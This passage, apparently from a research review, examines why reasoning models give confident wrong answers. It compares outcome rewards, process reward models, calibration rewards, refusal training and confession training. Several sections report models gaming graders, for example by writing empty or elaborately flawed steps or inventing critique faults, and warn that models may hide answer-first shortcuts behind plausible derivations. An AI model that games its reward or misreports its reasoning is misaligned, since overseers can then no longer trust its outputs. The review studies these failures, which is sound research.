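Wrong answers are probably long because longer reasoning often helps models solve the training problems, as it did for R1-Zero. The incentive to answer does not explain their length, since a one-line guess and a page of unsuitable algebra score the same if both end in the same number.

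### Why the doubt goes missing

The grading argument also doesn't fully explain why models leave out their doubts. A program that checks only the final number would give full marks to an answer of 12 followed by a warning that the method may not fit, so the model could guess and still be honest about it.

One suggested explanation is that training text contains few failed attempts. Textbooks and answer sites mostly publish finished solutions, and people have little reason to post an attempt that failed. A model that imitates such text would learn to carry an argument through to its end. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require counting the finished solutions and admissions of failure in a training corpus, then training models on different mixtures of the two. The evidence considered here concerns hedging rather than admissions of failure, and some of it counts against this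 explanation.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more expressions that weaken a claim, such as "I think", than expressions that strengthen one. The pattern reversed in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training. Pretraining text evidently contains enough hedges for a model to learn them, although "I think" is a much weaker admission than "I am stuck".

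The reward model the researchers tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened statements 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Judging by their choices, people similarly disliked weakened statements but did not prefer strong ones. These results fit Sadi and colleagues' finding that most wrong answers were worded plainly.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how reward models score hedged and unhedged answers to school mathematics questions. Four models scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 25% to 47% of cases. When both answers were wrong, these four and a fifth model scored the hedged one higher in at most 27% of cases. A lower score for hedging may be reasonable when the answer is correct, but readers are better off when a wrong answer comes with a warning.

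Human feedback therefore explains the missing doubts better than outcome supervision does. If an automatic check rewards the final number and a reward model scores the prose around it, training encourages the model to guess and then to state its guess plainly. How far this applies to a particular reasoning model depends on how its developer combined the two kinds of training.

Training can make a model less well calibrated as well as less likely to hedge. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right. They matched less well afterwards, as an OpenAI chart reproduced by Kalai and colleagues shows.

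### Confidence in the wrong problem

The grading argument assumes that a model can roughly estimate its chance of being right. This assumption fits cases in which models identified a flaw and answered anyway, such as GLM-5.1's attempts at impossible tasks, but not cases in which a model is confident because it mistakes an altered puzzle for the famous original.

Suppose such a model gives its answer a 95% chance of being right, but the answer is wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, the expected score from answering, based on the model's estimate, is (0.95 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.8 points, so the model answers and loses 3 points. It would still answer with a threshold of 0.9. Announcing a penalty changes how confident the model must be to answer, but doesn't correct its overconfidence. Applying the penalty during training might reduce that overconfidence, provided the training problems include some that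 look familiar but need a different method.

Kalai and colleagues treat unfamiliar questions, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, as a separate source of error. Another of their examples helps show why pretraining might not correct such mistakes. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot distinguish a sentence about a woman from one about a man after "completely out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. But if one were 1,000 times as common as the other, always choosing its ending would be wrong only once in 1,001 cases. Similarly, a model that did not distinguish a famous puzzle from a rare variant would be penalised very little in pretraining.

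In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make such mistakes even when they know the relevant facts. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across 2,925 questions, error rates in one version of the test ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models that got a question wrong often answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. On 500 everyday questions similar to the car-wash one, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

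To explain these errors, Hu and colleagues propose that a model first picks out a key feature of the prompt and then retrieves a task associated with it. In the car-wash question, "50 metres" suggests choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" suggests checking what the job requires. Let the shortcut be the feature and task that lead to the wrong answer. Under their assumptions, the probability of the shortcut answer divided by that of the correct one is at least approximately

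(frequency of the shortcut / frequency of the correct pairing) × (confidence in the shortcut answer / confidence in the correct answer)

Each confidence is the probability of the answer given that the model has selected that feature and task. The shortcut is by definition the more frequent pairing, and the researchers assume that confidence in its answer is at least as high, so the wrong answer is more probable.

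The theory also relies heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two features. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a decisive condition can help only by changing that weight. Hu and colleagues limit the assumption to features that rarely occurred together in training. They expect that a model may avoid the error if it has seen the features together often enough to learn which one matters. The theory is therefore most useful for its prediction that training on examples where the familiar feature is present but the unfamiliar condition decides the answer should reduce the failure.

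It is unclear whether reinforcement learning makes misidentification worse. Jang and colleagues say they could not determine which part of reinforcement learning caused the rigidity they found. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with several models trained in different ways. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was rewarded only for correct answers, is the closest to a test of plain outcome supervision. It scored 43.0% on the altered AIME problems against Qwen's 51.5%, and 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems against Qwen's 38.0%. Both differences are within the margins of error.

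Absolute Zero Reasoner, which sets its own tasks and checks its answers by running code, did much worse, at 33.5% and 22.6%. But it was also trained on different problems, so its lower scores cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of outcome rewards. It compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate reference solutions to programming problems. After imitation, the model's improvement in choosing a suitable algorithm depended largely on recognising the original wording. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the improvement when the same task came with a new story. Rewarding results can apparently help a model rely less on a problem's wording. However, the right method stayed the same in that experiment, whereas an unpuzzle keeps the familiar wording but makes the familiar method wrong.

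## Rewarding sound steps instead of correct answers

Under outcome supervision, o1's unproved "yes" about the chameleons would get the same reward as a proof. Process supervision scores the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its answer, so it could give such an argument a lower reward. This works only if the grader recognises that a method doesn't suit the problem even when each line looks correct.

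### From labels to a score

The grader is usually a process reward model, which learns to judge steps from solutions with a label on each step. People supplied the early labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Later methods used sampling instead of people to label steps. Math-Shepherd, as *LeanPRM* (2026) describes it, has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a similar approach to produce 1.5 million step labels.

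Such labels still come from final answers. If a wrong method leads to a wrong answer, most continuations will fail and the step will get a low rating. But nearly every continuation of o1's chameleon argument would end in "yes", the correct answer, so its unsupported inference would get a high rating.

After training, the reward model gives each step of a new solution a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities:

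solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying ten step scores of 0.98 gives a solution score of 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.3, the solution score falls to 0.25. Thirty steps at 0.98 give only 0.55, so the product slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but the choice hardly mattered in the main experiment, where 78.2% of problems were solved with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

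A developer can use the score to pick the best of many solutions without changing the model that wrote them. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes what the model writes.

### Two early experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school problems in GSM8K. For each version of the model, annotators checked 200 solutions with correct answers, and the researchers recorded the percentage that contained at least one wrong step. The table gives this percentage and the percentage of final answers that were wrong.

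| How the model was trained | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Wrong step despite a right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Imitated human solutions | Process reward model | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4 | 12.7 |
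| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8 | 12.9 |

Rewarding only final answers produced almost the same rate of wrong answers as imitating worked solutions, but many more unsound steps. The paper's headline improvement, from 14.0% to 3.4%, is less clear evidence for step labels. The 14.0% comes from PaLM, a different and larger model, and the version that reached 3.4% used a reward model trained only on final answers. The last four rows also differ by much less than the annotators disagreed. The 3.4% would be 0% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 6.8% if one annotator was enough.

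Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the outcome reward model's predictions matched the step labels better than the answer labels it was trained on. They caution that this may be specific to GSM8K. In short arithmetic problems, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict wrong answers can learn to spot wrong steps. Learning to predict wrong answers would help less on problems where a bad argument often reaches the right answer.

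Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the harder MATH problems and a model based on GPT-4. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the solutions chosen by the process reward model were right 78.2% of the time, well ahead of those chosen by an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, and the one trained on step labels again did better.

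These are all rates of correct final answers. The experiment shows that step labels help to find right answers, but the researchers did not count the unsound steps in the chosen solutions or use the reward model's scores to train the model that wrote them. Their labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer. This selection made the labels about 2.6 times as informative, and such solutions are close to the failure this report discusses. However, unsound solutions with right answers received much less attention.

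The reward model still missed some persuasive mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and got 1/6. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from, so the correct answer is 1/3.

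### Validity and fit

A careful grader could correct the miscount in the ball problem because it is a false statement, but a borrowed method may contain no false statement until its last line. The table shows grades for the solution that Claude 3.5 Sonnet borrowed for the altered round-table problem, in which the second of three speakers must sit next to both of the others. The counting lines come from the original solution.

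| Line | Does it follow from the lines before? | Does it fit the question? |
|---|---|---|
| The second speaker sits next to the first and the third | Yes | Yes |
| So all three sit consecutively | Yes | Too weak, since the second must also be in the middle |
| There are 120 possible trios | Yes | Ignores the speaking order |
| Ten of the trios are consecutive | Yes | Ignores the speaking order |
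| The probability is 10/120, or 1/12 | Yes, for three consecutive seats | No, the answer is 1/36 |

Suppose a grader compares each of the five lines only with the ones before it and gives each a probability of 0.95. The solution's score, the product of these probabilities, is 0.77. If the grader recognised that the second line replaces the condition with a weaker one and gave that line 0.1, the score would be 0.08. The score depends on how the grader judges the second line, because the counting after it is correct under the weaker condition.

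Checking validity means asking whether each step follows from what came before, while checking fit means asking whether the argument, if every step is granted, answers the question as stated. The two overlap, because a strict reader would reject the last line of an argument that doesn't answer the question as a non sequitur. But the reader would have to go back to the question to notice the problem, since the preceding line alone gives no reason for suspicion.

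Step labels can capture whether a step fits the problem if annotators are told to judge this. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution and defined a major mistake as a step that is false or must be undone before the correct solution can be reached. Lightman and colleagues used a neutral label for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions, but counted these steps as positive when scoring solutions. This made little difference on ordinary problems (78.2% against 77.4%), but in a solution borrowed from another problem, the neutral labels might be the only sign that the method doesn't fit.

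### Whether graders use the question

A grader cannot check whether a solution answers the question without using the question, and some reward models seem to use it surprisingly little. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question and left only the solution. A small process reward model choosing among 16 solutions raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question and to 66.1% without it. Removing the question lowered accuracy more for a grader built on Llama 3.1, from 33.0% to 31.1%, but that grader kept most of its gain over the 24.8% for a single solution.

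A solution usually restates enough of its question for a grader to infer the rest, which would explain this result even if graders don't ignore questions altogether. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong questions, the Llama grader's choices were worse than a single unselected solution, at 23.2%. Changing the numbers in a question also changed the scores a great deal. Neither result gives much assurance that graders would catch a borrowed method. A borrowed solution may restate the famous problem, and a grader that relies on the restatement would then judge the solution against the wrong question. Sensitivity to changed numbers may not help either, since the altered round-table problem keeps the original numbers.

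Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, also paired solutions with unrelated questions. Scores from one grader, Skywork, typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM mostly stayed high. An unrelated question is a much cruder mismatch than a changed condition, so even Skywork's result doesn't show that the grader would detect a hard perturbation.

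Newer graders write out an assessment before they give a score, which at least gives them a chance to compare the argument with the question. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and Logeswaran (2025) trained one on 1% of the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and it outperformed graders trained on the full set at finding errors and choosing solutions. But the assessment can still be wrong. The frontier models tested in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* on VAIR, a set of solutions with correct answers but damaged reasoning, also reasoned about the solutions they wrongly accepted.

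### A prover that assesses its own proof

The grading rules in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) consider whether a proof addresses the problem. The verifier gives a proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error, a severe omission or "does not actually address the required problem". A prover that cites a paper must still prove the cited result, a rule that would have disqualified ChatGPT's invented "Quoted Theorem" in First Proof.

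The verifier learned from proofs that experts had scored. It wrote a list of faults and a score, and earned more the closer its score was to the experts':

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the same model supplied both the ratings and part of the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar problem in graders that compare pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict with a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and a smaller grader did so in 44%.

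They then trained a prover to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Before this training, the prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. If the response followed the required layout, its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the prover's own score) × (quality of its assessment)

A worthless proof earns 0 if the prover presents it as complete and 0.24 if the prover accurately describes its faults. A complete proof that the prover correctly recognises as complete earns 1. Unlike DeepSeek-R1's rule, this one rewards the prover for admitting that an attempt failed, so it directly targets the model's failure to express doubt.

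The final system kept 64 candidate proofs per problem, assessed each one 64 times, and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that when it failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified the real faults in its proof, but they do not say how often. They compared the system with other models but not with a copy trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is hard to tell how much that reward contributed.

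### Counting unsound steps after training

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same set of about 9,000 problems. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and the other for its whole solution, scored from 0 to 10 against a rubric that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for that problem. The rubrics listed what a sound solution had to do, such as checking the conditions for an operation before using it. The table counts four kinds of flaw in solutions that reached the right answer.

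| Flaw | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump to the right result ("Miracle Steps") | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The rise in the last row may come from longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips. The errors in the two middle rows are most like borrowed methods, which also rely on conditions the model hasn't checked. Unchecked operations fell by half, but unproved assumptions fell by only 22%.

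Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the solutions. Human reviewers found its judgements fairly reliable and not biased towards the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher model. Still, an ordinary process reward model was much worse at detecting these flaws. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, was 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the rubric model.

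*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a mismatch between answer and reasoning was extremely rare on MATH-500. Mang and colleagues included harder competition problems and counted even harmless errors, so both findings can be right. The benefit of grading steps probably depends on how often bad arguments lead to correct answers in a given set of problems.

A rubric can check whether a method fits the question because the rubric's writer sees the question, but the writer may also mistakenly reuse the solution to the original problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself failed many of the unpuzzles. Mang and colleagues discarded problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference. This helps protect the rubrics from such mistakes, but it could also remove the altered problems from which a model would learn the most.

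No known study tests step-trained models on hard perturbations. *Seirênes* (2026) uses the hard set that Huang and colleagues built, but it trains models against distracting additions to the problem instead of rewarding sound steps. A simple test would be to give Mang and colleagues' two models the original and altered problems and count how many wrong solutions follow the old method. For now, the claim that step rewards reduce borrowing is inferred from results on other kinds of flaw.

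### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns a high score, including text that exploits a grader's mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with step scores as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attributed about 43% of the score gain to style. A model this small would struggle on the AIME under any reward, so the grader's near-perfect scores matter more than the low accuracy.

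Qwen's grader led models to avoid errors by writing very little, while Skywork's led to elaborate but flawed reasoning, which is very close to the failure that process supervision is supposed to fix. A poor step grader could therefore teach a model to elaborate wrong methods more convincingly.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), models rewarded only for their steps learned to write empty or nonsensical responses, or to stop after a single step. *EST-PRM* (2026) found that reordering or adding steps could change graders' scores even when the solution was no more or less correct.

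One remedy is to keep a reward for the answer, which empty text cannot earn. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) mixes the two with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

reward = λ × (process reward) + (1 − λ) × (outcome reward)

The relative weight of the rewards matters. *Stop Summation* (2025) recommends adding a checkable reward of this kind, but in its experiments, training collapsed after 365 steps when the process rewards were doubled. Adding the checkable reward also brings back some of the original problem, since an unsound argument with the right answer still receives the outcome reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a stricter scheme for programming that rewards the reasoning only if the code works. Shao and colleagues instead kept retraining the verifier on proofs from the improving prover, so that the verifier could learn from those that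 had been hard to judge.

Step rewards don't always help, even when there is no obvious gaming. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), only the paper's own method clearly beat reinforcement learning on answers alone, and the researchers conclude that the quality of the step scores is critical. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why one large training effort gave up on process reward models. The developers found it hard to define a step and to label steps reliably at scale, and they judged the benefit too small for the extra computation. They still considered these reward models good at choosing among finished solutions.

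### Better text or better reasoning

A step grader evaluates only the text the model writes. If the model reaches its answer without relying on the written steps, training might improve the written argument without changing the process that produced the answer. Mang and colleagues found signs of such a shortcut. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems on which it had written Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. Such a model could learn to hide the jump behind a sound derivation. The text would then be sounder but less faithful, and readers would lose a visible sign that the model had the answer before the argument.

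Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision should make reasoning easier to interpret, because it rewards steps that people endorse. This is a good reason to expect readable text, but such text can still misdescribe the computation. A better argument is that rewarding correct steps should make the text more useful to the model that writes it, and so make the model more likely to rely on it. The small models that Wang and colleagues trained on sums relied on the written step only if it was usually correct in their training examples.

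Another precaution is to grade only the finished solution, not the chain of thought. The reward for DeepSeekMath-V2's prover has terms for the proof and the self-assessment but none for the reasoning that precedes them. This removes the direct pressure to make that reasoning look good. It is still unclear whether either precaution keeps the reasoning faithful, because these experiments did not measure faithfulness before and after training. A first test would be to alter a step in solutions from Mang and colleagues' two models and compare how often the answer changes.

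### Machine-checked proofs

The strictest possible step grader is a program that checks formal proofs. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements in which each entry B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Mathematicians do not write their papers this way, but proof assistants such as Lean check proofs in a formal language with similar strictness, and they reject a proof with a missing step however fluent the prose around it is.

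Lean guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the question. Lean would accept a proof that ten of the 120 trios at the round table are consecutive. If the formal statement included the speaking order, Lean would reject any proof of 1/12. Even a perfect proof checker therefore catches the borrowed method only if the translation into Lean doesn't already contain the same mistake.

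In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of automatic formal translations of statements from graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. One example is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A literal translation would be false, because the empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could attain a maximum. A faithful translation has to add that the set is not empty.

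Lean's conventions can also turn a doubtful claim into a provable one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses a Lean function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Suppose a question asks for a proof that the least number with some property is below 10. If no number has the property, the question rests on a false assumption, but its formal version reduces to the claim that 0 is below 10, which can be proved in Lean.

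Translating a proof into Lean can silently correct its errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the system corrected a student's small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, because the Lean statement would not otherwise compile. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong.

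Formal proof still leaves people much less to check, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. It also offers a plain way to admit a gap. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the words "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem".

Checking the formal statement is harder to automate than checking the proof. A sentence may have several faithful translations, so a program cannot just compare the result with a reference translation (*Beyond Compilation*, 2026). *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to score whether the translation preserves the objects, the direction of each implication and the order of the quantifiers, but this again relies on a grader that can be wrong. *AIProver* (2026) has the model match each clause of the original theorem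 to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, then look for anything in the formal statement that was not in the original. For the borrowed round-table solution, this check should show that the formal statement leaves out the speaking order.

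## Training models to say how sure they are

A model that keeps using unsuitable methods would do less harm if it flagged the answers readers should doubt. Three skills could produce such a warning. The first is estimating the chance that an answer is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers given 70% confidence are correct. The second is recognising that a question has no answer as stated, as with Lily's cookies. The third, and the most relevant to borrowed methods, is recognising that a method does not apply, as when counting trios at the round table ignores the speaking order. Training that improves one of these skills may leave the others unchanged.

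### Imitating refusals

An early approach used examples to teach models to refuse. For *R-Tuning* (2023), researchers tested a model on the questions in a training set. They then trained it on the correct answers, each paired with a statement of certainty if the model had answered correctly or uncertainty if it had not. In a stricter variant, the model learned to answer the questions it had missed with a refusal such as "I do not know the answer". Models trained this way refused unanswerable questions at very high rates, while models with ordinary training seldom did.

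This training mainly teaches the model to estimate roughly whether its answer will be right. A missing fact, an arithmetic slip and an unsuitable method all get the same label, so the examples don't show when the method was at fault. The labels also reflect what the model could do when its answers were checked, so they go out of date if later training improves it.

### A reward for accurate confidence

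Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because it scores the model's current answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is called the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

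p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model can reduce the penalty (q − p)² to zero by stating its true chance of being right, while its stated confidence doesn't affect p². The table shows the calculation for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
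| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

An honest report scores p² on average, which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This depends on both the first c in the formula, which rewards correctness, and the choice of penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.21. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, the honest attempt would average −0.31 even with the reward for correctness, and the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0.

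Since p² is never negative, this reward gives a model no reason to abstain. It encourages the model to answer every question and state its true confidence, which leaves the reader to decide which answers to trust. The stated confidence also applies only to the answer, so o1's unproved "yes" about the chameleons could have earned the maximum reward of 1.

### What the calibration reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and on a set of 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third. They compared the new reward with an ordinary reward for correct answers.

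Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after the answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent and calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training task and reward | Accuracy on that task | Calibration error on that task | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
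| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with calibration | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on the training tasks by less than a percentage point and greatly reduced the calibration error. The model rewarded only for correctness seems to have given near-100% confidence on everything. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, which is what a model that is right 63% of the time would get if its confidence were always 100%.

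The calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was above 0.2, which is still large. After training on HotpotQA, the models could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. One variant was first trained to imitate uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek R1. It was the best calibrated of the models trained on mathematics, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

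Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that assigned 73% confidence to every solution and got 73% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would never help a reader find the wrong ones. In mathematics, the calibrated model ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether answers were right, ranked them correctly 78% of the time, but it requires running a second large model.

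Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty helped much less than the reward did, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the calibrated model to skip this analysis, its error rose to only 0.09.

A newer approach, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Confidence in the reasoning is closer to a judgement of the solution method, but it would help with arguments like o1's only if training penalised confidence in unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer.

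Longer reasoning can reduce overconfidence without any such reward. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every valid timetable for a set of courses, or every group of numbers with a given sum, and then to state their confidence in the list. With short reasoning, models found few of the solutions but were nearly certain they had found them all. With long reasoning, they found more and were less confident. Even with thinking on, however, Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the timetables on average, and its confidence was off from that figure by about 77 percentage points. Prompting a model with "Wait, there may be other solutions" also helped, which suggests that it had stopped searching too early.

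### Training on unanswerable problems

Models need different training material to learn to recognise flawed questions. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models refuse less. To counter this, they tried replacing 10% of the training problems with competition problems that o3-mini had altered to have no answer, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. A model earned 1 for correctly solving a sound problem or for answering "I don't know" to an altered one, and 0 otherwise.

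The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model refused after training without and with the altered problems.

| Model | Word problems | New altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 |

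The smallest model learned to refuse only when altered problems made up 30% of the training mixture. For the other models, a mixture with 10% raised refusal by far more than ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it.

Accuracy on sound problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points. The largest drops, of 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models, were on a competition set with only 40 problems. When half the training problems were altered, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on sound problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%.

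The evidence that refusal transferred beyond mathematics comes from factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every factual question in the test was unanswerable. A model that refused everything outside mathematics would have scored 100% on them. Adding answerable factual questions would show whether the models could tell them from unanswerable ones.

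The reward could also teach a model to refuse problems because they are hard. Suppose a model assigns probability u to a problem being flawed, and probability p to solving it if it is sound. The average reward is (1 − u) × p for answering and u for refusing. If u and p are both 10%, answering gets 0.09 and refusing gets 0.10, so refusing has the higher reward even though the problem is probably sound. Some of the training examples would have encouraged this directly, since reviewers found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had not produced a valid unanswerable problem.

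A refusal can be right for a bad reason, just as an answer can. On the blackboard problem with the missing starting number, the retrained model correctly replied "I don't know", but explained that infinitely many lists would fit. Exactly four lists fit, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. The reward checked only the phrase in the answer box, so it did not penalize the false explanation.

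This training comes closer than the other methods considered so far to teaching a model that a familiar problem may have changed. But in the training examples, the correct response to a changed condition was always to refuse, whereas a hard perturbation or an unpuzzle must be solved by a different method. A model trained this way might even reject a sound unpuzzle as flawed.

### Admitting a known failure

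A model can also recognise that it has failed but not say so in its answer. If training rewards only correct answers, whether the model admits failure depends largely on chance. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model first learned from examples to report its failures. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only solved puzzles.

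The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. On average, that share fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and it rose in half of the runs, so outcome supervision did not consistently suppress admissions in this experiment. However, the share admitted varied between 19% and 85% when the researchers changed only how the computer divided up the same calculations.

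Feng and colleagues made the habit steadier by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts. With this penalty, the small models solved fewer puzzles, but a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more. A more direct approach is to reward the admission itself.

Confession training rewards a model for reporting honestly on its own answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a prompt and then, in response to a further message, writes a report. The report lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit a fault without lowering that reward.

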